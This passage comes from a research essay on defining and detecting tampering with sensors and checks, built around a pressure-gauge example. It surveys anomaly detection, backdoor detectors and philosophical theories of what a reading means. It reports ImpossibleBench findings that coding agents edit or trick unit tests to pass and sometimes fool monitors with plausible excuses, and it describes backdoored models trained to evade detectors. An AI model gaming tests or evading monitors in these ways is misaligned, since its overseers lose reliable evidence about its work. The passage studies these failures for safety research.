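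As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the result that the learning process would have reached under a fixed default policy. For the vessel, the overseer would use the average that the gauges would have shown under a maintenance rota drawn up in advance. The controller could not change that average by choosing which gauges to service. But the researchers warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a plant, which needs to allow for unplanned repairs.

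### Independence from the verdict

These ideas suggest a condition that a specification could place directly on maintenance. Once the evidence that a gauge is faulty is given, the decision to service it must be independent of the verdict. In symbols:

> P(service | evidence of a fault, verdict that the correction favours) = P(service | evidence of a fault)

Suppose piston tests show that each of the ten gauges is 0.6 bar out, so the evidence of a fault is equally strong for all of them. The controller violates the condition because it services a gauge with probability 1 if the correction favours "safe" and probability 0 if it favours "unsafe". The honest technician satisfies the condition if they order the work by something unrelated to the readings, such as the gauges' serial numbers.

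The condition applies to the policy regardless of motive. The fixed instruction to service the highest reading first therefore violates it, as does a controller that hides the overpressure only as a side effect. A log of the work gives weaker evidence, because someone who picks five of the ten gauges at random will pick exactly the five high ones one time in 252.

Independence removes the bias but does not make the average accurate. If someone corrects five gauges at random, the average is 0.06 bar out in 79% of cases and at least 0.18 bar out in the rest. The condition also does not detect careless repairs, so the plant still has to test each gauge afterwards.

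A more serious limit is that the readings are often the evidence of a fault. The overseer computes the verdict from the readings, and a reading above the average also suggests which way a correction will move it. If all the readings count as evidence, the verdict adds no information, so every policy satisfies the condition, including one that services exactly the gauges that caused the alarm. If none of the readings count, the condition forbids ordinary good practice, such as checking a gauge because its reading differs from the others.

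A compromise is to count only a gauge's distance from the average, in either direction. At first this seems fair, since all ten gauges are 0.6 bar away from it. But suppose the rule is to service the gauge that is furthest out, and the first one happens to be high. Correcting it lowers the average, which makes the other high gauges look worse and the low ones look better:

| High gauges corrected | Average | Distance of remaining high gauges | Distance of low gauges |
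|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10.24 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 10.12 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 10.00 | none left | 0.30 |

The rule picks a high gauge every time until the alarm stops. If the first gauge had been low, the rule would have picked the low ones, and the average would have risen to 10.6. The evidence determines every step after the first choice, so a controller that can make that choice decides the verdict, like the child choosing a parent. Choosing the first gauge by coin toss would satisfy the independence condition, but would still hide the overpressure half the time.

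Maintenance that responds to alarms has a similar bias, even though no controller causes it. A gauge that reads too high causes false alarms and gets fixed, but one that reads too low may go unnoticed.

The plant can avoid this by testing all ten gauges on the piston before correcting any, and by treating the vessel as unsafe until all ten are right. The evidence then comes from the standard, and the order of corrections no longer matters. But a fault that develops between tests will usually show up first in the readings, and somebody will have to use them to decide which gauge to check.

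## Can the difference be learned from untampered examples?

A written rule covers only the cases its writers thought of. Another approach is to collect cases in which the instruments were certainly sound and train a computer to recognise when a new case is different. For the pressure vessel, the examples could come from a period when technicians tested every gauge daily. The hard part is deciding which differences should count as tampering, because a repair and a falsification both differ from an ordinary day.

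### The normal reason for a good reading

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out a proposal of this kind in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts their footage very accurately. The owner wants to know whether the model expects the diamond to stay in the vault or expects someone to tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay.

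*Mechanistic anomaly detection* begins with cases in which nobody tampered, so the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers look for the explanation of the model's predictions in those cases, and ARC calls this explanation the normal reason. They then check whether it also explains the prediction in a new case.

The normal reason the image stays the same might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image does not change but the arrangement of atoms does, so this explanation no longer holds. If the robber feeds the cameras a recording, the image no longer comes from light in the vault. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the explanation. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the swap was a large disturbance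 that happened to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC suggests that it may be reasonable to define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

The gauge normally reads 9.7 bar because the pressure is 9.7 bar. In world 2, it reads 9.7 because it senses 10.3 and the controller has subtracted 0.6. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual data and could miss this, since a reading of 9.7 is not unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model that predicts the reading.

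The model therefore needs more information than the commands and readings, which are the same in both worlds. Suppose it also receives the flow of gas into the vessel and the amount of dust in the air. To predict the next readings well, it may have to infer whether the gauge is fouled, and a detector could look for that inference. Engineers who write a world model by hand don't need such a detector, because they have named the variables for pressure and dirt. But in a learned model, it is possible that nobody knows which of its millions of numbers represent the pressure.

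### What counts as an explanation

A computer can't check whether an explanation applies unless someone has defined "explanation" formally. One possible explanation, which ARC calls teleological, is that the model predicts a steady diamond because its training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds are steady. This doesn't help here, because training also rewards accurate predictions of what tampered cameras will show. A mechanistic explanation refers only to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the kind of inputs it receives.

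If the model works like a detailed simulation of physics, ARC does not expect anyone to be able to prove from its weights that diamonds stay where they are. ARC has instead tried to formalise heuristic arguments. These assume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and further considerations can overturn them. In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of a heuristic argument.

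Let *f*(*x*) be how strongly the model predicts, on input *x*, that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the definition has to let the detector determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary among trusted cases, and how much from something new.

### Prime numbers and their impostors

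There might be no efficient way to tell which of two quite different mechanisms produced a given result. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains this worry with the Fermat test for prime numbers.

To test a number *n*, one picks a smaller number *a* and divides *a*^*n* by *n*. The number passes if the remainder is *a*. For example, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2^15 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. Every prime passes for every *a*, and most non-primes that pass for one *a* fail when a second is tried. A few non-primes, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

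Primes pass because of a theorem of Fermat's. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. The number 561 passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors (3, 11 and 17) gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. By Fermat's theorem, *a*^560 then leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that does not divide *a*. It follows that *a*^561 leaves the same remainder as *a* for all three primes, and therefore for 561. In general, a composite number *n* is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides it twice and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*.

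Suppose people knew only the Fermat test and had formed the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass. They ask a computer for a large prime with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the computer may well return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond, being prime to the diamond being in the vault, and a Carmichael number to tampering. An AI searching for plans that will look good on camera could end up with tampering in the same way.

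Mathematicians have efficient tests that identify Carmichael numbers as composite. One of them, the Miller-Rabin test, looks at intermediate steps of the calculation. For a prime *n*, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 give 1 when squared. For 561, the calculation with *a* = 2 passes through 2^140, which leaves a remainder of 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. But people used the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests of this kind in the 1970s. Machine learning might similarly find a good predictor without finding the test that detects tampering.

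The essay's author knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that cannot be efficiently told apart, but saw only about a 20% chance that a general theorem guarantees distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If tampering is sometimes indistinguishable, no efficient procedure for recognising it would exist, so neither training a model to answer questions honestly nor inspecting its internals would help. ARC suggests some fallbacks for that case, such as making the sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the task. Another is to make accidental tampering practically impossible and then look for signs of a deliberate attempt in the system that proposes the plans.

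### The first benchmarks

Roger and colleagues turned the diamond example and three other situations into datasets in 2023. Each case consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the *trusted* cases, the measurements always match the outcome. In the *untrusted* cases they may not, and the detector has to learn without being told the true outcomes. Every measurement looks good in both *real positives* and *fake positives*, but the outcome was achieved only in the real positives.

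| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The greatest shine and hardness in the vault, and whether its printed contents mention a diamond | The robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock and two altered functions produce the expected results |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
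| Text properties | A passage with conditional instructions for editing it | Whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The main instruction does not apply, but others add similar content |
| Function correctness | A program and its test cases | Whether each test passes | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and every test uses two equal numbers |

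The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways of turning those models into detectors, mostly by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity:

- The *evidence-of-tampering probe* learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered and only partly succeeded, and the hope is that the probe will also recognise complete success.
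- The *dirtiness probe* learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, on the assumption that the fake ones look stranger than the real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all measurements are positive from the model's internal activity, then trains a probe on the trusted cases using what remains.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model but leaves out the combined result for untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. The model then has less opportunity to learn that tampering leads to a good combined result.

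The score, usually called AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For comparison, the researchers trained simple baselines on the measurements alone and estimated an upper limit on the score with a probe given the true outcomes.

On the diamond dataset, all four techniques beat the baselines. The evidence-of-tampering probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The techniques came close to the ceiling according to the paper's summary table, but not according to its results section. On the stories, all three types of probe beat the baselines but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. On text properties, the evidence-of-tampering probe clearly beat the baselines but was well below the ceiling. No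 technique was significantly better than the baselines at judging whether functions were correct.

Roger and colleagues suspect the last two datasets are partly to blame. Neither contains failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering, and the models were poor at predicting whether the functions would pass their tests.

The researchers' definition of tampering mentions "intention", but they generated the examples in these datasets themselves, and no AI was trying to avoid detection or stood to gain from it. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because the detector in the apple-collecting experiment also worked well until an agent trained against it.

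The diamond scores also do not show what a detector does in a case that matters for maintenance, when the instrument has changed but its reading is right. The researchers removed from the test any program in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. The pressure equivalent is a gauge that someone has fixed at 9.7 while the pressure is 9.7.

### Quirky models and backdoors

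Later experiments used models with two known ways of reaching an answer. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer as well as they could when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". The detectors were trained on easy Alice questions and tested on picking out the Bob cases among harder ones. They scored 0.95 on average, but a detector could succeed by recognizing the name alone. The researchers then gave each character a range of names and used different ones for training and testing, which made the task harder on some datasets.

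Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the harder version and found no detector that worked for all models and subjects. Among detectors that scored each case without access to other test cases, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors given the whole batch of unlabelled test cases beforehand reached 0.94 and 0.79.

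For Llama, these averages combine high scores on the arithmetic subjects (0.89 to 0.97, averaged over all detectors) with scores about as good as guessing on the others (0.42 to 0.53). On some of the other subjects, Llama had not really learned to treat Bob differently, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did poorly on questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, where Llama had learned to treat him differently.

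One result does support the basic idea. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.93 even when Alice and Bob gave the same answer, so it was responding to something other than the answer.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different technique. They tested it mainly on *backdoors*, hidden rules planted in a model that change its behaviour when a trigger appears. The trigger was a tag in the prompt in one model and a biography implying that the user was a software engineer in another.

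The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each one, it records the model's error on some trusted examples and on the new case. If the errors rise and fall together, the new case probably depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it tends to depend on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary answers, and its errors follow a different pattern.

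This detector scored at least 0.98 in every test on language models. Keenan and colleagues also used a model trained to make its internal activity look the same with and without the trigger. Detectors that read the internal activity scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on it, while the new method scored 1.00. However, the model had been trained to evade the older kind of detector, so the experiment does not show how the new method would do against a model trained to evade the new one.

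The technique also requires trusted examples in which both the mechanism and the output were normal. Before a plant added a gauge's readings to the trusted set, technicians would have to test the gauge at several pressures to rule out a stuck needle.

### A new reason is not always a bad one

Keenan and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers through an image model trained on other subjects. The photographs formed a separate cluster, far from the normal images, although nobody had tampered with anything. A plant's first replacement gauge could stand out in the same way.

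ARC recognised this problem in its original proposal. A diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the cameras. If the trusted cases include no attempted thefts, they contain no examples of a clever defence either, so the detector may flag such a defence as well as tampering.

Whether the detector flags a repair depends partly on how common repairs are in the training cases. ARC assumes that a few of these cases may involve tampering, and that the overseers can put an upper limit on the share that do. The complete set of legitimate reasons could be any set that explains all but that share of the good readings. The detector clears a new case only if every such set explains it.

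Suppose the overseers are sure that falsified gauges account for at most 1% of the "safe" readings in the training data. The actual shares might be as follows:

| Reason for the "safe" reading | Plant with many replacements | Plant with few replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, original gauge | 90% | 99.4% |
| Low pressure, replacement gauge | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Falsified gauge | 0.1% | 0.1% |

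In the plant with many replacements, no set of reasons reaches 99% without replacement gauges, so the detector clears them. It flags falsified gauges, because the other two reasons reach 99.9% without them. In the plant with few replacements, the original gauges alone account for 99.4%, so the detector flags replacement gauges too. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.2% would solve this, but the overseers would need to know that falsification was that rare. A new kind of repair has a share of zero, so no limit would clear it.

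ARC proposes a partial remedy that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody steals the diamond, or if the AI stops a thief, both sensors give good results because the diamond is there. If a robber tampers with both, each gives a good result for a separate reason. The detector would look for the earliest point where the causes of the two results meet, and accept new events before that point as long as the results still agree because of the diamond. Whether this works depends on details of the theory of explanation that ARC had not settled.

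The remedy would help with a replacement gauge, whose readings agree with those of the other gauges because they all respond to the same pressure. Whether it would help with false offsets depends on what the detector has to explain. A false offset of 0.6 bar on two gauges doesn't change why they rise and fall together, because both still follow the pressure. But if the detector has to explain why both read below 10.0, it can flag the offsets, because the pressure is not below 10.0.

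Roger and colleagues warn that looking for traces of failed tampering, such as disagreement between sensors, cannot distinguish an AI that tampers successfully from one that protects the sensors against somebody else. Suppose a robber attacks two cameras and the AI defends both. If the AI had defended only one, the cameras would have disagreed, just as they would if it had tampered with only one.

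Maintenance leaves the same traces as tampering. If the controller subtracts 0.6 bar from each of five gauges, one at a time, the gauges disagree until it has finished, whether it is repairing or falsifying them. A probe trained to treat disagreement as evidence of tampering would treat every half-finished repair the same way.

Causal models offer another way to use several instruments. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates faults in a process, which it calls mechanistic, from faults in a readout by whether they spread. A real overpressure also affects whatever depends on the pressure, such as the flow through an outlet, while dirt in a gauge affects only that gauge's reading. A flow meter could therefore help tell world 1 from world 2 before anyone adjusts the gauge. But the model assumes that anomalies are independent, which would be false if a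 controller falsified the gauge and the flow meter together. The separation is also less clear when a controller acts on the gauge's reading, because a false reading can then change the pressure.

A plant could add past repairs to the trusted examples so that familiar kinds of maintenance no longer looked unusual, but someone would first have to establish that those repairs were genuine. Detection would be more useful for screening than for defining tampering. As with the nuclear plants' transmitters, a flag could prompt a test against a standard.

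### Coding agents that edit their tests

AI agents that write software already face a version of the gauge problem. Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run it and compare the results with expected values. An agent with write access to the tests can make faulty code pass by changing them. But a test can itself be wrong, and then changing it is the right repair. The finished work looks the same in both cases, because a test failed, the agent edited it, and now it passes.

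*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by deliberately breaking the tests. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for single programming problems and SWE-bench for repairs to large software projects. The *one-off* version changes the expected value in one test, and the *conflicting* version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent's instructions are to follow the written task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that obeys cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

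For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that each altered set of tests failed both the known correct solution and a solution that changed nothing. This left 349 tasks in each version. They tested models current in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These rates measure disobedience rather than falsification. In one task, an altered test wrongly required a copied object to have a different class from the original. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and correctly explained why the test could not be right. This change repaired the test but counts as cheating because the instructions forbade any edits. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, test edits accounted for over 79% of the cheating cases for Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. The classification does not separate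 edits that corrected a test from edits that made it useless.

Other methods of passing tests could not be mistaken for repairs. GPT-5 once wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Another agent wrote code that counted the calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call. Tests passed in these ways provide no evidence that the code works.

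Taking away access has drawbacks similar to those of banning contact with the gauges. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits without hurting performance on those tasks, but it did not prevent tricks such as the error code. Clearer instructions worked very well in some settings. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. Strict instructions helped less on SWE-bench, where the rate was 66% with a looser version and 54% with the strict one.

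The researchers also had two Claude models check records of the agents' work for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Some agents gave a plausible engineering reason for what they did. One task was to stop a program from using outdated names for its settings, but the altered test expected the value stored under an old name. The agent made the program prefer the old name, citing compatibility with earlier versions, and the monitor accepted this.

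Giving the agents a way to report a bad test worked better for some models. When they could end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. A pressure controller could have a similar command that reports a suspect gauge and leaves the adjustment to a technician.

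## Does any definition avoid both intent and an informal notion of truth?

Definitions of tampering fall into six kinds, and each kind takes something as given.

| Based on | Tampering is a change that … | Taken as given |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | moves a gauge too far from the median of the others | Most of the gauges are sound |
| Information | makes the readings less informative about the pressure, or less often right under the reading rule | The variable *p*, the reading rule and its tolerance |
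| Reference standard | leaves the gauge out of tolerance when a technician compares it with the standard | The standard's value and its independence from the controller |
| Procedure | breaks a clause of the written maintenance rule | The listed procedures and the people who sign permits |
| Purpose | falls outside the conditions the designers intended, or serves to obtain a verdict | The designers' intentions or the controller's preferences |
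| Normal mechanism | produces good readings for a reason absent from the trusted cases | The trusted cases |

Every entry in the last column is a variable in the world model, an object or list that people trust, or somebody's purpose. This suggests, but does not prove, that every possible definition must depend on one of these.

### How much of this is a proof?

The argument against tests based on readings alone also establishes part of this conclusion. It applies to any definition whose inputs are the same in world 1 and world 2, and the controller's policy can also be the same in both. A definition that tells the worlds apart must therefore use the state, which is the only other input available in a world model. The alternative is to rule out one of the worlds by assumption, for instance by limiting how far a gauge can drift. This argument covers every definition a verifier could apply,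 including those nobody has proposed yet.

But it does not show that a state variable is informal, or that a definition must refer to anyone's intent. The only support for those claims is a survey of six kinds of attempt, and a seventh kind might succeed. The category of trusted objects and lists is also so broad that almost any evidence fits into it, which makes the general claim hard to refute but not very informative.

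### Truth inside the model

Defenders of a formal definition can reply that the world model already contains an exact notion of truth. Each state assigns a number to *p*, and the sentence "the pressure is at most 10.0 bar" is true in a state if that number is at most 10.0. The verifier can also compute whether the reading is within 0.1 bar of *p* before and after a command, which separates world 1 from world 2. This calculation doesn't involve the designers' wishes or any notion of truth beyond comparing two numbers.

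The main safety requirement is itself that *p* stay at or below 10.0 bar, so anyone who accepts that requirement as formal cannot reject a tampering clause merely because it mentions *p*.

The reply is that *p* is only a symbol, and the equations don't determine whether it refers to the pressure in the actual vessel. Logicians often express truth with Alfred Tarski's schema, in which "the pressure is 9.7 bar" is true exactly when the pressure is 9.7 bar. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objects in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) that the schema names the correspondence between a statement and the world without explaining what it consists of. This does no harm inside the model, where the statement corresponds to a number in the state, but somebody still has to connect that number to the actual vessel.

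Suppose a short pipe with a valve joins the vessel to the gauge. An engineer writes a model with a single pressure variable, *p*, and compares it with a year of readings, all taken with the valve open. The readings fit equally well whether *p* stands for the pressure in the vessel or at the gauge's port. Then the valve closes and traps gas at 9.7 bar in the pipe, while the pressure in the vessel rises to 10.3 bar. If *p* stands for the pressure at the port, the gauge is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. The safety requirement also holds, since *p* is 9.7. So the tampering clause is no worse off than the safety requirement, but a single mistake about what *p* refers to can defeat both.

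Adding the sentence "*p* is the pressure in vessel V-101" to the model does not solve the problem, because "V-101" is another symbol. In practice, an engineer connects that symbol to the tank by reading a metal tag on the tank with the same label. This works well, but it happens outside the model.

### A gauge of the port or of the vessel?

A better model has separate variables, *p* for the pressure in the vessel and *q* for the pressure at the port, with *q* = *p* whenever the valve is open. This lets the verifier represent a closed valve. But, as with the informativeness condition, the engineer still has to choose which variable the tampering clause refers to. The equations are the same either way, so they cannot determine whether the gauge is a gauge of *p* or of *q*.

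Aircraft altimeters raise the same question. According to *Altitude Definitions & Measurement*, from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's online textbook, an altimeter fundamentally measures air pressure. Pilots use it to find their altitude, while engineers mainly want the air's density and use altitude as an indirect guide to it. Near sea level, pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height. If the weather lowers the pressure by 10 hectopascals, an altimeter that nobody has reset reads about 80 metres too high, even though it senses the pressure perfectly. The pilot turns a knob to remove the 80 metres. This adjustment corrects the reading if the instrument is an altitude gauge, but would falsify it if the instrument were a pressure gauge marked in metres.

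Philosophers study a general version of this problem, which is how one physical thing can be about another. Several have tried to explain this without assuming a mind that has already assigned the meaning. If one of their theories worked for gauges, a specification might be able to derive the right variable without the designers having to supply it.

### What a reading carries information about

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability of its being so is 1 given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge, but less than 1 given the background knowledge alone. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is still fuel if, given its reading, it is certain that there is. Dretske treats this information as objective, so tracks in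 the snow carry it whether or not anyone can read them.

This objectivity would suit a specification, but the theory does not determine whether a reading is about the port or the vessel. Suppose the gauge is exact and the valve is always open. A reading of 9.7 then carries the information that the port is at 9.7 bar, and the pressure at the port carries the information that the vessel is at 9.7 bar. By Dretske's *xerox principle*, information passes along such a chain, so the reading carries both pieces of information. Dretske accepts that a signal generally has no single informational content.

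Dretske also holds that information cannot be false. If the valve closes and the two pressures differ, the gauge stops carrying information about the vessel but does not carry misinformation. To be useful to an operator who sees 9.7 while the vessel is at 10.3, a theory must count the reading as wrong.

In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes objects to the demand for certainty. He takes up Dretske's example of an attendant who knows the pressure in a boiler by looking at a gauge. Citing 150 years of work on errors of observation, he replies that the attendant could know at most the reading. Dretske had argued that a lower threshold would break the xerox principle. If each of two links in a chain held with probability 0.91, for example, the whole chain might hold with a probability below 0.9. Suppes thinks real-world information does decay this way as it passes from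 one source to another.

Suppes's version fits real gauges better because their channels are probabilistic, but it favours the wrong variable. The vessel can affect the reading only through the port, so the readings can't carry more information about the vessel than about the port. They carry at least as much information about the bending of the metal tube inside the gauge as about the port. If an instrument measured whatever its readings were most informative about, every gauge would measure its own parts.

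### How a reading can be wrong

Another simple theory holds that a symbol represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* presents an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the causal theory, the thought "cat" represents cats or crumpled paper, since either can cause it, so the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* because the theory adds whatever causes an error to an "or" list of things the thought represents.

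On this theory, a reading of 9.7 would represent "the vessel is at 9.7, or the trapped gas is at 9.7, or the vessel is at 10.3 and somebody has subtracted 0.6". The reading in world 2 is then correct. Tampering could never make a gauge wrong, since each new way of tampering would add to what the reading represents.

One response is to count only the causes that operate under suitable conditions, which for the gauge could be an open valve and no offset. But an engineer who lists these conditions has already decided that the gauge is supposed to report the pressure in the vessel. If it were supposed to report the pressure at the port, a closed valve would also be suitable.

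Dretske later answered that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions. He saw that this might not be enough. Some bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Their magnets failed if the function was to indicate where oxygen is low, but worked perfectly if it was to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The field corresponds to the port and the mud to the vessel.

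### Selection history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan determines what a signal represents from the history of whatever uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of frogs, which snap at anything small, dark and moving. Snapping fed their ancestors only when the moving thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's visual signal represents food. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies similar reasoning to monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. On this account, each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

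The plant vents the vessel when the gauge reads high. Venting has prevented accidents when the pressure in the vessel was high, but has only wasted gas when the high reading came from gas trapped in a pipe. Plants have kept such gauges and alarms because they prevented accidents. By Millikan's reasoning, the gauge therefore represents the pressure in the vessel, and closing the valve can make its reading false. The operators want this answer, and it follows from past causes and effects rather than from anybody's thoughts.

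The encyclopedia questions whether the theory excludes the nearer links in the chain, because venting at the right time also required the pressure at the port to match the pressure in the vessel. The philosopher Karen Neander answers that evolution favoured responding to the nearer thing as a means of responding to the more distant one, and never the reverse. Likewise, a gauge responds to the pressure in the vessel by responding to the pressure at the port.

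It is harder to say why the chain should stop at the pressure, since high pressure strains the wall, a strained wall can burst, and a burst vessel can kill people. Neander and Millikan stop at different points, as a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski shows. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red. They climb a hill every morning to enjoy the sunrise, and so happen to avoid predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan holds that the new brain state represents the absence of predators, because that is what helped the kimu survive. On Neander's theory it represents red, because the kimu's eyes cannot detect the absence of predators.

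Suppose the controller lets in a corrosive gas that weakens the vessel's wall until it could burst at 9.5 bar, while an accurate gauge shows 9.7 and the verdict is "safe". Under a theory like Millikan's, the verdict could count as false, because running the vessel helped in the past only when the wall could withstand the pressure. On that view, the controller has corrupted the evidence. Under a theory like Neander's, the gauge is still right about the pressure, and the controller has damaged the vessel without tampering with the instrument. An engineer cannot choose between these theories from selection history alone.

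### Do gauges get their functions from their makers?

People design gauges but not frogs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts describes a long disagreement over how much this matters. Neander thinks an artefact acquires a function as soon as someone selects it for a purpose, even if it has no history of serving that purpose. On this view, a person who picks up a shoe to pound in a nail gives the heel the function of a hammer. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas also begin with the designers, who supply a plan for using the object, but they add that there must be a justification for believing the object's physical properties will make the plan work.

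Millikan relies more on history than on intention. An artefact's main function is whatever earlier artefacts of its kind did that led people to reproduce them, and the makers' intentions are only one cause of that reproduction. Beth Preston goes further, arguing that intentions are copied too. People form the intention to make plates only in cultures that already have plates, so it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first.

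Even if Preston is right, selection history gives an awkward answer for the pressure gauge. Manufacturers make similar gauges for boilers, tyres and diving cylinders, and all these gauges have been good at reporting the pressure at their own ports. The history of the type therefore suggests that this gauge's function is to report the pressure at its port, although the pipe connecting it to the vessel lets it measure the pressure there. If the plant follows a widely copied design, the pipe has its own history, since earlier plants kept the arrangement because it protected their vessels. An investigator could establish this from accident and maintenance records without asking what the first designer intended.

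A plant with a new design has no such history. Millikan handles new inventions with *derived* functions. A can opener meant to work in a completely new way has the function of opening cans, even if it fails, because its maker intended it to open them. So selection history could free a definition from the designers' intent when the arrangement is an old one. For a new arrangement, Millikan's theory relies on that intent again, while a theory without derived functions, such as Preston's, has trouble giving a failed prototype any function.

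There is also a practical difficulty, because a gauge's history does not affect how it behaves, so an ordinary world model leaves it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Dretske's in which a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble an exact replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the fuel. Dretske argues that the gauge is not broken, since it was never supposed to do anything. A verifier that knows only the present state cannot tell such an accident from a real gauge that has failed. Someone has to use the history to justify a label such as "gauge A measures *p*", and the verifier has to trust that label.

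### Meaning from adjustment

A gauge's own history may be enough to give its readings meaning, even if the gauge has no ancestors. In a later essay, *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and its territory carry exactly as much information about each other, so information theory doesn't explain why the map is about the territory and not the reverse. On Demski's account, the map is about the territory because the mapmaker changed the map to fit it.

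The idea suits instruments well. When a technician adjusts a new gauge until it agrees with known pressures in a vessel, it becomes a gauge of that vessel. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests something similar about Swampman, who is an accidental replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson in a thought experiment. His thoughts might mean nothing at first but soon acquire meaning as his brain adjusts them to fit his surroundings. A gauge of an entirely new design could likewise become a gauge of a particular vessel on the day it went into service.

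Tampering is hard to define because the controller adjusts gauges too. Suppose it keeps adjusting a gauge to read 0.6 bar below the pressure in the vessel. One could argue that the gauge now accurately represents "the pressure minus 0.6 bar". To avoid this, a definition has to state whose adjustments count, or distinguish adjusting a gauge to make it accurate from adjusting it to produce a belief. Demski draws a similar distinction to the second one for human speech, to explain what lying is. For a controller, it would require looking at the purpose of each adjustment, as the intent-based definitions do.

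### Finding the pressure in a learned model

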